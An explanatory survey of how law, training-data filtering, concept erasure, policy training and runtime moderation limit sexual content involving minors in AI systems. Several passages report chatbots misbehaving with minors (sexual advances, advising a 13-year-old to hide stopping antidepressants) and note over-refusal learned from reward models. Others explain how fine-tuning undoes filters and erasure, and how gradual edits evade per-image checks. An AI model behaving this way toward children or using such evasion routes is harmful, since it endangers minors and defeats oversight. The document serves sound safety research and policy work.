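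Companies that host finished work can make more room for art. Adobe prohibits content that sexualises minors and "lacks literary, artistic, political, or scientific value". Fandom, which hosts fan encyclopaedias, has a *Child safety policy* that covers cartoons but may exempt genuine art, such as images from well-known films. A Fandom moderator can look up the film and see what the scene does in it, which isn't possible when a chatbot is asked to write a new scene.

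### The gamer's dilemma

OpenAI's exception for art covers gore but not a sexual scene involving a child. Most people probably make the same distinction about fiction in general. They will shoot characters in a video game but would be appalled by a game in which the player abused a child character. In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck asked what justifies the difference and called the problem the gamer's dilemma.

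If virtual murder is excusable because nobody dies, as its defenders usually argue, then virtual child abuse should be excusable too, because no child suffers. Someone who finds that conclusion unacceptable must either condemn virtual murder as well or find a morally relevant difference between the two. The possibility that virtual abuse might lead to real abuse is such a difference only if there is evidence that this happens and that virtual murder has no similar effect.

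Christopher Bartel proposed in 2012 that virtual child abuse differs from virtual murder because depicting it produces child pornography, which has no counterpart in depictions of murder. He relied on the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that even wholly invented child pornography eroticises inequality and so harms women, who still live with unequal sexual relations. Luck and Nathan Ellerby objected in 2013 that a game could include virtual abuse without depicting it, for example by cutting away, and many people would still think it wrong to play. Accepting Levy's argument may also mean condemning much pornography about adults, since it eroticises inequality too.

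Rami Ali argued in 2015 that people are comparing different sorts of game. They imagine murder in a war story or a contest, where killing serves some further aim, but they imagine child abuse in a simulation played for the sake of the act. A serious story might include either crime, and a simulation whose only point is to enjoy killing a helpless person looks disturbing too. Luck replied in 2018 that this does not resolve the dilemma. One reason to agree is that plenty of games treat killing as light entertainment, but hardly anyone would accept a game that treated child abuse the same way.

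Ali's answer still helps with generated erotica. Readers of crime novels seldom want to commit the murder, but erotica is meant to arouse, so someone who requests a sexual scene about a child character probably wants to enjoy the abuse itself. This justifies judging the request more harshly than a request for a murder mystery. But legislators who believe that only harm to others justifies punishment still have to identify a victim.

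### The law on drawn and invented minors

In the leading US case, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down part of a 1996 federal law that banned any sexually explicit image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-made pictures and films with young-looking adult actors. Earlier rulings had allowed bans on child pornography because making it abuses a child, but this law also covered material that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The Court noted that serious literature deals with teenage sexuality, citing Shakespeare's Juliet, who is thirteen. It also held that a mere tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify banning speech.

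Congress could still use obscenity law, and did so in 2003. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code covers obscene drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings that show a minor in sexually explicit conduct. Prosecutors need not prove that the minor exists. Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Adobe's policy lists nearly the same kinds of value.

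A second clause in the statute covers some images without requiring them to meet the whole test. In 2008 a federal judge in Iowa held that clause unconstitutional in *United States v. Handley*, a case about manga, or Japanese comics. Christopher Handley then pleaded guilty under the obscenity clause and received six months in prison. In 2011 a federal appeals court in another part of the country upheld the second clause.

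In February 2025, a district court judge in Wisconsin ruled in *United States v. Anderegg*, a case under this statute, that private possession of AI-generated images was protected but producing them was not. The judge relied on a 1969 Supreme Court decision about obscene material kept at home. The government appealed. The images in the case were realistic, but the same reasoning would protect a drawing kept at home.

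In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, possessing certain pornographic drawings of children, even privately, can bring up to three years in prison under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. The law applies even if the child is imaginary. The picture must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must either focus on specified parts of the body or show one of a list of sexual acts. A figure with some adult features still counts as a child if the "predominant impression" is of a child. The offence covers images but not written stories.

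Australian federal law covers written descriptions as well as pictures if reasonable people would find them offensive in all the circumstances. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a New South Wales judge held that characters from *The Simpsons* could count as persons under laws against child pornography. Altered *Simpsons* characters also appear in the press cases that Christensen and Vickery collected, nearly half of which were Australian. In one case, a 17-year-old whose friend had sent him cartoon images as a "joke" was not charged.

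Japan's child pornography law protects real children. When parliament made private possession a crime in 2014, it left out manga, animation and computer graphics of invented characters. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld a conviction over computer graphics that an artist based on photographs of a real girl. A separate obscenity law still restricts the distribution of explicit drawings. A comic that is legal to own in Tokyo could therefore lead to a prosecution in Sydney, so a company with users in both cities has a good reason to apply the stricter rule everywhere.

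### Disney's complaints to Meta and Character.AI

Rights holders can act without these laws. After the reports about Princess Anna, Disney demanded that Meta stop using Disney characters this way. Futurism quotes a spokesperson who said Disney "did not, and would never" authorise such scenarios and was particularly concerned about minors. Meta called the newspaper's testing "manufactured", but changed how its chatbots behaved.

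Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025, citing ParentsTogether Action's findings. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) quotes Disney's allegation that chatbots based on its characters were "known, in some cases, to be sexually exploitive". The legal demands concerned copyright and trademarks. According to MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025), Disney also complained that young people would believe it had licensed the chatbots.

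Character.AI removed the characters. According to TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use*, the company replied that users had created them and that rights holders may decide how people interact with their property. In January 2026 the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) cited press coverage of the removal in a lawsuit accusing Character.AI of exposing children to sexual conversations.

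The published examples support Disney's wider complaint better than its sexual one. A chatbot based on Rey from *Star Wars* advised a supposed 13-year-old on how to hide that she had stopped taking antidepressants. An Eeyore chatbot suggested to another that her birthday guests had come to mock her. The Georgia Virtue's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report* describes a chatbot based on Maui, from the film *Moana*, that accused a 12-year-old of sexually harassing the heroine. All three replies are alarming, but none is a sexual advance. ParentsTogether Action's summary attributes most of the advances to chatbots that played invented adults, such as a 34-year-old art teacher, or imitated celebrities. Disney owned none of these characters and had no right to demand their removal.

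## Limits built into the model before release

Character.AI removed its Disney characters without changing the model behind them. Developers can also build limits into a model before anyone uses it. They can delete material from the training data, weaken a concept that an image model has already learned, or train a language model to follow a written rule. Deleting data is meant to prevent the model from developing an ability, while training it to refuse usually leaves the ability in place and teaches the model not to use it.

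### Finding abuse images among billions

Nobody can check billions of training images by eye, and in most countries few people may lawfully look for CSAM. Developers therefore rely on hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of known abuse material. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. A perceptual hash, the kind Microsoft's PhotoDNA uses, stays much the same when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture.

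Neither kind can detect an image that no hotline has catalogued. To find uncatalogued images, developers use a classifier, a model that scores how likely an image is to show abuse. OpenAI removes the CSAM it detects in its training data and reports confirmed cases to the authorities, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

Legal pornography has no comparable list of fingerprints, so developers use classifiers to find it and must choose a cut-off score. A low cut-off removes more pornography, but also more images of swimwear, breastfeeding and Renaissance paintings.

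### What Thiel found in LAION-5B

The best-documented failure of this process concerns LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that developers used to train several popular image models. LAION, the German nonprofit that built the collection, distributed links and captions but not the images, so anyone training a model had to download the images from the web. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of the collection for child sexual abuse material.

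Thiel described the method in an interview for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). He began with the entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be sexual, and sent their links to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such material, then verified the matches. Thiel next searched the collection for entries whose mathematical representations resembled those of confirmed images, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check. A classifier from Thorn picked out images that might show abuse but matched no known fingerprint. The researchers viewed no abuse images themselves, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

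Courthouse News' *AI text-to-image generators being trained on images of child sexual abuse* reports a total of 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed just over 1,000. About 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked, so developers who downloaded the collection earlier may have trained on more such images. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what the search found.

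LAION withdrew the collection on 19 December 2023. Cleaning it was difficult because, as Thiel pointed out to Hendrix, a public record of the deleted links would have been a directory of abuse images. LAION (2024) therefore deleted about 65 million entries at once, chosen by their classifier scores and by keywords, so that anyone comparing the old and new versions could not easily pick out the few that linked to abuse images. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries, including most of the pornography.

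LAION matched the collection against more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and found 2,236 suspect links. It calls this figure a strict upper bound on the links known to those organisations, which is mostly fair, since many of the links were probably dead. LAION also says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. That goes too far, because its exact fingerprint matching misses altered copies and the lists leave out unreported abuse.

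LAION had filtered the original collection with its own classifier and keywords. According to Thiel, a child-safety organisation could have helped it remove every known abuse image while it was assembling the data. LAION now recommends that anyone building such a collection obtain fingerprints of known abuse images from these organisations.

The new version of the dataset does not change models that developers had already trained on the old one. In late 2023 Thiel estimated that thousands of models derived from a single early release. Thiel could find the problem only because LAION had published its data, and suspected that models with secret training data had the same problem to varying degrees.

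### Keeping children and sexual content apart

Deleting every abuse image from the training data would not be enough to stop a model from producing sexual images of children, because models can combine things they learned from separate images. PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* reports that, before Thiel's study, researchers thought models produced such images only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and harmless photographs of children. The developer therefore also has to leave adult pornography, photographs of children, or both out of the training data.

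Thorn and the group All Tech Is Human recommend removing depictions of children from any training data that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google, among others, have pledged to follow their recommendations, though Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that the industry does not consistently curate data this way.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how well pictures of children can be filtered out of training data. They chose to filter out children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". The best of more than 20 automatic detection methods found 93.9% of the pictures that showed a child. It would miss about 8.5 million such pictures in a collection of two billion images if 7% of them showed children. It also flagged 35% of the pictures without children, and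 only about a third of the pictures it flagged showed a child.

Creţu and colleagues then trained image models from scratch, some on complete datasets and others on filtered ones. They could not lawfully test for CSAM, so they asked the models for pictures of a child wearing glasses. Like nudity, glasses change how a person looks and can make it harder to tell whether the person is a child. Human raters decided whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

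If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With the filtered models, at most 12 attempts were enough for a 95% chance of success, so at least 22% of individual attempts succeeded. A determined person could easily make 12 attempts.

Filtering did make the children in the images look older. Raters judged them to be seven or eight on average in images from unfiltered models, and about 15 in those from filtered models. That difference may matter to offenders looking for younger children, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

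The test used pictures of faces and clothed bodies, and Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's ability to produce CSAM may differ from its ability to add glasses. Their models were also much smaller than commercial ones. The researchers expect filtering to work less well on larger datasets, where the same detection rate leaves more images of children in the data.

### What filtering does to everything else

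Filters also remove things that often appear with their target. In Creţu and colleagues' experiment, models trained without most pictures of children drew older mothers. On one of the two datasets, they were also worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures had children in them.

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in 2022 after it filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. It reported in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* that models trained on filtered data sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women. Filters for sexual content remove more pictures of women, partly because the web contains more sexualised pictures of them and partly because the classifier may be biased.

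According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, filtering changed the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI reduced both changes to about 1% by giving the remaining pictures of women more weight in training. It also loosened the filters for its next image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* says this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

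Loosening the filters made sense for a company that could also check requests and outputs, but it would have been riskier for an open-weight model.

### Whether filtered models stay filtered

The most encouraging evidence on tampering comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology relevant to biological weapons from the training data, then tried to teach the subject to the finished models. They measured the models' knowledge with harmless stand-in questions and did not test sexual content.

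O'Brien and colleagues filtered training documents in two stages. A keyword search passed any document with fewer than two listed terms, and over 90% of the text passed this way. A classifier then screened the rest. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keyword search caught, about 8% of the main training documents. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

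The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, generally fail within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, and every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried failed when someone both retrained the model and supplied the information.

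Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite this work as evidence that careful data curation makes models harder to misuse, but it is probably weaker evidence when applied to sexual images. Laboratory biology consists of many specific facts, and someone trying to restore them to a model has to supply nearly all of them. A sexual scene requires hardly any specialist knowledge, so a model can often put one together from ordinary training material.

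Creţu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. After further training, their filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones to produce an image of a child wearing glasses. When they trained models on photographs of a particular child, filtering made no detectable difference to whether the images resembled that child, so it would not protect a girl from a classmate making fakes of her.

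They also simulated a perfect filter, using a cartoon creature that first appeared after an existing open model had finished training. The model could not draw the creature. After further training on pictures of it, the model drew the creature wearing glasses in 87 of 100 images.

### Erasing a concept from an image model

Retraining a large image model from scratch is expensive, so developers also try to weaken a concept in a model they already have. Gandikota and colleagues introduced a well-known method, Erased Stable Diffusion, in 2023. The method trains a copy of a diffusion model to estimate the noise in a picture differently whenever the prompt names the unwanted concept:

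**ε_θ(xₜ, c, t) → ε\*(xₜ, t) − η [ε\*(xₜ, c, t) − ε\*(xₜ, t)]**

- *xₜ* is a partly noisy picture, and *t* is the step of the process it has reached.
- *c* is the text naming the concept, such as "nudity".
- *ε\** is the noise estimate of the original model, which stays frozen. It appears both with the text *c* and without it.
- *ε_θ* is the estimate of the copy, whose parameters *θ* the developer is changing.
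- *η* is a positive number that sets how strongly to push away from the concept.

The expression in square brackets is the difference that the word "nudity" makes to the original model's estimate. An image generator normally adds a multiple of this difference to move the picture towards the prompt. Here the developer subtracts it, so the copy learns to move the picture away from nudity.

Suppose that, for one value in the picture, the original model estimates 0.50 without the word and 0.60 with it. The difference is 0.10, so if *η* is 1, the target is 0.50 − 0.10, or 0.40. The developer adjusts *θ* to bring the copy's estimate closer to 0.40, then repeats the process with other noisy pictures and other steps. The frozen original model supplies all the targets, so the developer needs no collection of nude photographs.

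The effect also depends on which parameters the developer changes. Changing only the layers that connect words to the picture mainly affects prompts that name the concept. Nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so Gandikota and colleagues changed the other layers to target it.

Later evaluations of concept erasure have been less encouraging. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu and colleagues distinguish between a model that has become unlikely to produce a concept at all and one in which the edit only interferes with how the prompt guides the image. Prompts alone cannot reliably tell the two apart, so they also gave models visual cues and altered the generation process, which could reveal knowledge of the concept that prompts had missed.

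Amara and colleagues (2025) studied the damage caused by concept erasure using EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. Erasing one concept often suppressed or distorted others that looked similar or had related meanings. For nudity, the affected concepts might include swimmers, wrestlers and medical illustrations.

The most serious weakness of concept erasure seems to be that it may not last. *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning a model, even on unrelated material, could bring erased concepts back. If a furniture company fine-tuned a model from which nudity had been erased so that it could draw the company's chairs, it might unintentionally restore some of the model's ability to generate nudity.

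Even if erasing nudity from a model lasted, it would be a poor fit for many rules on sexual content. It can't allow a nude oil painting of an invented woman while refusing a nude of the user's neighbour, because the same ability produces both. It also wouldn't stop someone from making an image of a stranger in a bikini. Erasure suits a service that should never produce nudity, such as a picture generator for primary schools, much better than a general one.

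### Training a language model to follow a rule

A language model can take context into account, so its developer can teach it a rule with exceptions. The simplest way is to fine-tune it on example answers. An example answer for the love scene between two hotel guests might include the flirtation but end before the sex. The model may copy the pattern without learning the reason for it, and refuse to answer a question about contraception because it contains similar words.

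Developers therefore often add a reward model, a second model that scores answers. In this process, called reinforcement learning, the chat model writes several answers to the same request, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This can cover far more situations than anyone could write examples for, but the chat model also learns the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model gives every refusal a high score, the chat model will refuse too much.

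A more recent approach, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason about the policy before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the steps. The developer collects harmless and harmful requests and labels each with its category, such as sexual content. A capable reasoning model receives each request with the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer uses a reward model to filter out poor results, then removes the policy text and fine-tunes the target model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy by itself. Reinforcement learning often follows.

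Pathmanathan and Huang tested this with several teacher and student models, and found that the students could retain unsafe behavior from before the training even after learning to reason about safety. This behavior was inconsistent. For many of the requests that a model had answered unsafely, at least five of eight new answers were safe.

They exploited this by generating eight answers and choosing the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three safety benchmarks. They describe the loss of general ability as minimal, but their table shows average drops of about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a test of general knowledge. A company using this method would also have to generate eight answers for every one it returned.

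### One reward model, several policies

All these methods normally build in a single policy. An adult fiction service and a homework helper need different policies, and training a separate reward model for each is expensive. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* presents a reward model that takes the policy as input along with the conversation and scores the answer against it, so the same answer can get a different score when the policy text changes.

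Its developers taught it to do this partly by rewriting the policies. They took real conversations and added or removed policy categories so that the same answer became allowed or forbidden. They also wrote stricter and looser versions of a rule, and kept a pair only if a statistical test confirmed that the stricter version forbade nearly everything the looser one did.

The sample policies they used for testing show how much the limits can vary:

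| Policy for | Allowed | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Game studio | Romantic gestures, declarations of love, mentions of sex crimes without an explicit scene | Nudity and revealing outfits |
| Public prosecutor | Mentions of sexual behaviour and sex crimes without an explicit scene | Other sexual content |
| Language-learning company | Family-oriented lessons about relationships | Sexual terms and explicit language |
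| Arab publisher of children's books | Simple compliments such as "You look nice" | Other romantic or sexual content |

The game studio's policy would let one hotel guest tell the other that she loves him, but not while she is wearing a bikini by the hotel pool. The studio allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. A villager in the game could report a rape to the town guard, although the game could not show the rape. The language-learning company would probably exclude even the report.

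On a test of 200 conversations under policies like these, the configurable model scored 94.6% on F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged items that violate a rule) and recall (the share of violations the model flags). Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, scored 84%. On a harder test with long and unusual policies, the configurable model scored 75.8% and Llama Guard 13%.

The researchers then used the configurable reward model to train a small chat model for the game studio. With one of the two training methods, the chat model scored 0.80 for safety and 4.72 for helpfulness, compared with 0.87 and 3.59 when an ordinary language model supplied the rewards. The version trained with the configurable reward model was less safe, but it scored higher on the combined measure because it was much more helpful. A games company may accept a few more revealing outfits in return for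 better dialogue. No company should accept less safety in return for helpfulness where a rule concerns children, so such a rule needs its own minimum standard that helpfulness can't offset.

Only the reward model in this system is configurable, and each chat model trained with it still follows one policy. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) instead tried to make the chat model itself adjustable. A small separate network takes the chosen policies as input and generates an add-on for the model's parameters. Without it, a developer would need to train 256 separate models to cover every combination of eight policies that can each be on or off.

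In one test, switching off the policy on sexual content made the model reason less about that policy but had little effect on what it would write, and its answers remained safe. This is reassuring for a service used by teenagers, but it would be a drawback for a company that wanted to offer erotica to adults.

Policies can also contradict themselves, especially when several departments write them. In a test on 30 answers with sexual content, the configurable reward model flagged 26 when the policy forbade such content, one when the policy allowed it, and five when the policy did both. A contradiction mostly had the same effect as permission, which is the wrong default for sexual material. A company using such a system should check its policy for conflicts before using it to train a model.

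### Why open weights weaken every method

Creţu and colleagues measure the protection a model offers by the time someone would need to misuse it. That time is *t₁* + *t₂* × *Q*, where *t₁* is the time it takes to alter the model, *t₂* is the time per attempt and *Q* is the number of attempts needed. The company behind a hosted service can prevent most alterations, so it mainly has to make *Q* very large.

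With an open-weight model, a large *Q* gives little protection, because people can alter the model until *Q* is small again. The safeguard holds only if altering the model takes about as much effort as training a new one. Filtering fell far short of that standard in Creţu and colleagues' experiments.

Erasure and policy training are easier to undo, because both usually leave much of the original ability in the model, and further training can bring it back. If the unedited model is still available, people can also use that instead of undoing the edit.

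These safeguards still have some value in an open-weight model. Many people use a model without modifying it, and a teenager who gets a clothed picture instead of a nude one may give up. A company that builds an app on the model also starts from safer behaviour. But an open release can't be undone, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence before an open release than before a hosted one.

### Testing for something it is illegal to make

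That evidence is unusually hard to gather for CSAM. Developers normally test a safeguard by red teaming, which means trying to make the model do what it should not. A tester who gets a model to produce a realistic sexual image of a child has made an illegal image. OpenAI says that in the United States it is illegal to red team models with CSAM, "even simulated".

Developers can instead test the parts separately. They can check whether a model produces adult nudity and whether it produces children, then infer whether it might combine them. They can also use harmless substitutes, such as the child with glasses. If a substitute gets through easily, there is good reason to doubt the safeguard, but a safeguard that stops the substitute may not stop abuse material.

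The law can also hinder prevention. Gandikota and colleagues' method works on partly formed pictures of the concept to be erased, so a developer who used it to erase sexual images of children directly might have to generate illegal material. Erasing nudity in general avoids this problem but also removes lawful nudes.

OpenAI has supported New York's proposed Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would give clear legal protection to responsible work on detecting and reducing AI-generated abuse material. Such a law would reduce the risk of state prosecution, but it could not exempt a company from federal law.

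Britain has gone further. The bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 included provisions to let designated authorities test AI models for this purpose. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), published a month before the bill became law, the Internet Watch Foundation welcomed the provisions and offered to help with the testing. Limiting the exemption to designated testers makes sense, since a general one would give offenders an easy excuse, but it also means a small developer can't start testing on its own.

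The foundation's main criticism is that tests are permitted but not required. It wants a separate AI law requiring companies to show, before release, that nobody can adapt their systems to generate CSAM. It also wants developers to check training data against its list of more than three million fingerprints. Any maker of an image model could run that check now. But no open-weight image model could meet the first requirement if the regulator read it literally, because Creţu and colleagues found that further training undoes the effect of even a perfect filter. A workable law would have to specify how much effort an adaptation must take before a model counts as safe enough to release.

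## Limits applied while the service runs

After release, a company that runs a hosted service can keep checking what people ask for and what they receive. It usually runs several checks on the same request, because each one misses some cases.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague in a winter coat and asks an image service to show her in a summer dress. The request may be innocent.

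The service first checks the wording of his request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor that checks all text and images going into the image generator and blocks the request if any of them break the rules. A prompt check stops blunt requests before the company spends computing power on a picture it would have to throw away. But it can find little evidence of a violation when the wording is harmless, as it is here.

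OpenAI then uses hash matching to compare the photograph's fingerprint with those in Thorn's library and those of images its own child-safety team has flagged. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) also mentions blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. A match is strong evidence because somebody has already examined the original image and confirmed what it shows.

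Uploads also go through a classifier, because sextortion and generative AI keep producing new abuse images that match no existing fingerprint, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a nonprofit that builds free safety tools. OpenAI's guide for app builders, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends tools for both fingerprint matching and classification, including a Google service that ranks images by how urgently a person should review them.

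Checking uploads matters even when users aren't asking for a new image. OpenAI has caught people uploading CSAM and asking for a detailed description of it. Asking a chatbot to describe a picture is very common, so checking only the prompt may not detect this misuse.

The colleague's photograph passes because she is an adult in a coat. The request now reaches the model, which may refuse it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator built into the chat model, so the model can take the conversation into account. It can infer an age that nobody has stated, or ask the user whether the colleague knows about the edit. However, a user's arguments can sometimes lead the model to make an exception. They are less likely to sway a separate classifier because it doesn't take part in the conversation.

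OpenAI's monitor also checks the finished picture before the user sees it. This catches problems the user didn't request, such as a dress that comes out transparent. It can't establish whether the person pictured agreed to the edit.

If the prompt check, the model and the output check each independently missed one forbidden request in ten, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. The real share is probably higher, because a request that gets past one check often gets past the others for the same reason. For example, a lifelike picture of a woman in a swimsuit looks acceptable at every stage if nothing shows that she is a real person who never posed for it.

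### Why a series of mild edits needs a longer view

Suppose the man keeps asking for changes, each making his colleague's clothes or pose slightly more revealing. The last picture might pass for one she posted from a beach. The output check measures each picture against a fixed standard, without comparing it with the photograph he uploaded. The sexualisation is obvious only to someone who compares the first picture with the last and notices that every request went in the same direction.

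A review of the whole conversation can make that comparison. It can also pick up facts that change the meaning of later requests. If the man mentions early on that the colleague is a 17-year-old apprentice, a later edit that would otherwise have been distasteful becomes the sexualisation of a minor, even if the request doesn't mention her age. The same problem arises in written roleplay when a detail forty messages into a romance, such as a school exam the next morning, suggests that a character is a minor.

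OpenAI says that it uses "context-aware classifiers" and abuse monitoring as well as checks on individual prompts. Rereading a whole conversation after every message is expensive, though. For a conversation of 40 equally long messages, it means processing 820 messages' worth of text, compared with 40 if each message is checked once. A company can save money by rereading only at intervals, or only when a cheaper check finds something suspicious, but it will then notice some patterns late.

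Reviewing whole conversations produces its own false alarms, since a swimwear designer might make much the same series of requests. It also misses patterns spread over several conversations, which show up only in an account's history. The nine Grok users responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases on X would have stood out in any review by account.

### Human reviewers, bans and reports to NCMEC

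When an automated check flags something, a person may have to decide what it is. OpenAI says that its internal experts review material only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. Runway, which makes video generators, describes a similar sequence in *Our Approach to Child Safety*. It compares everything users provide with lists of known CSAM, runs a classifier to detect new material, and has people review everything flagged.

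A human reviewer can recognise a page from a medical textbook or notice that the same face appears in twenty requests. But human review is slow, and it can expose a wrongly flagged private picture to a stranger. Repeated exposure to abuse images can also damage reviewers' mental health.

If the reviewer concludes that the man has been sexualising his adult colleague, the company can close his account. When a company learns of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM), US law also requires it to report the material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, the American clearing house for such reports. The law does not require companies to search for CSAM.

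In September 2025 OpenAI said it reported all instances of CSAM, including uploads and requests, and immediately banned the accounts. It also sends NCMEC additional reports when there is evidence of ongoing abuse. Those cases need the quickest response because an uploaded photograph may show a child who is still being abused.

Many people reach OpenAI's models through another company's app. When one of these users breaks the rules, OpenAI tells the company and gives it a chance to ban that person. If the company lets a pattern of abuse continue, OpenAI bans the company.

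A banned user may open a new account or go to a competitor. OpenAI's investigators look for returning users, and the company has joined Lantern, a programme through which companies share warning signs of child exploitation. Lantern can help with users who move to a competitor only if that competitor also takes part.

Runway sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025. OpenAI's reports rose steeply the same year, according to the news story *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. ROOST warns that such figures reflect what companies detect and report, not how much abuse there is. A few companies send the overwhelming majority of reports. Thousands of other registered companies report too little or nothing, and those that report nothing may not be checking.

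### OpenAI's classifier of November 2026

In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced a new classifier for images that may be CSAM. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it. Organisations approved by OpenAI can use it free of charge, but they must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). An image flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive.

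Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, was 10%. The new classifier flags 520 images, including the same 100 abusive ones, so wrong flags fall from 900 to 420 and precision rises to about 19%.

The starting precision of 10% is invented, but the near-doubling doesn't depend on it. If a classifier finds the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags, its precision rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9. OpenAI's two claims are therefore the same finding stated in two ways. Neither includes the classifier's recall, the share of all abusive images that it finds. If the old tool missed half of them, the new one also misses about half.

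The improvement is still valuable because reviewers have about half as many images to check, and far fewer people have a stranger look at their lawful pictures.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown CSAM. The video service invideo AI said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

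These results measure different things. The figure from fal is precision for the classifier's highest-confidence flags, which should be higher than precision for all flags. A ban is a decision about an account, so invideo AI's figure is only a rough guide to how often the flags were right. SafetyKit's figure is recall for one kind of material, and a classifier that flagged every cartoon would score 100% on it. The result is still encouraging, because a system trained mainly on photographs could easily miss drawings.

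Precision also depends heavily on how rare abuse is among the images a company receives. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a test with 1,000 abusive images and 1,000 others, it correctly flags 900 images and wrongly flags 10, a precision of 99%. Among a million uploads of which 100 are abusive, the same classifier correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 10,000, so its precision falls below 1%. A company therefore can't assume that its precision will match fal's 72%.

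OpenAI (2026) published the classifier with a model card that describes how the company built and tested it. ROOST calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. According to the card, the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

The most troubling result is that the main signal missed a larger share of abuse images tagged as showing Black children than of those tagged as showing children of other racial groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signal caught about 61.3% of the images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups.

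This gap could also affect fingerprint lists, which grow when somebody finds and confirms new images. An image that classifiers miss may take longer to reach the lists. Lowering the cut-off score would catch more images of Black children, but it would also produce more wrong flags. Better training data might help without adding wrong flags, if the gap comes from a shortage of suitable images. Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which makes the cause harder to find.

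They praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, since its competitors publish none and nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better. The praise isn't entirely independent, because one of the article's writers, Camille François, works at ROOST, of which OpenAI is a founding member, but the point about competitors is fair. ROOST has also started research on the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, led by Rebecca Portnoff, who co-wrote the paper by Ó Ciardha and colleagues.

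OpenAI says that no other widely available classifier indicates whether CSAM may be AI-generated. Police could use this signal to decide which images to investigate first, but wrongly marking a real photograph as synthetic could delay a child's rescue.

### Warnings and 24-hour suspensions

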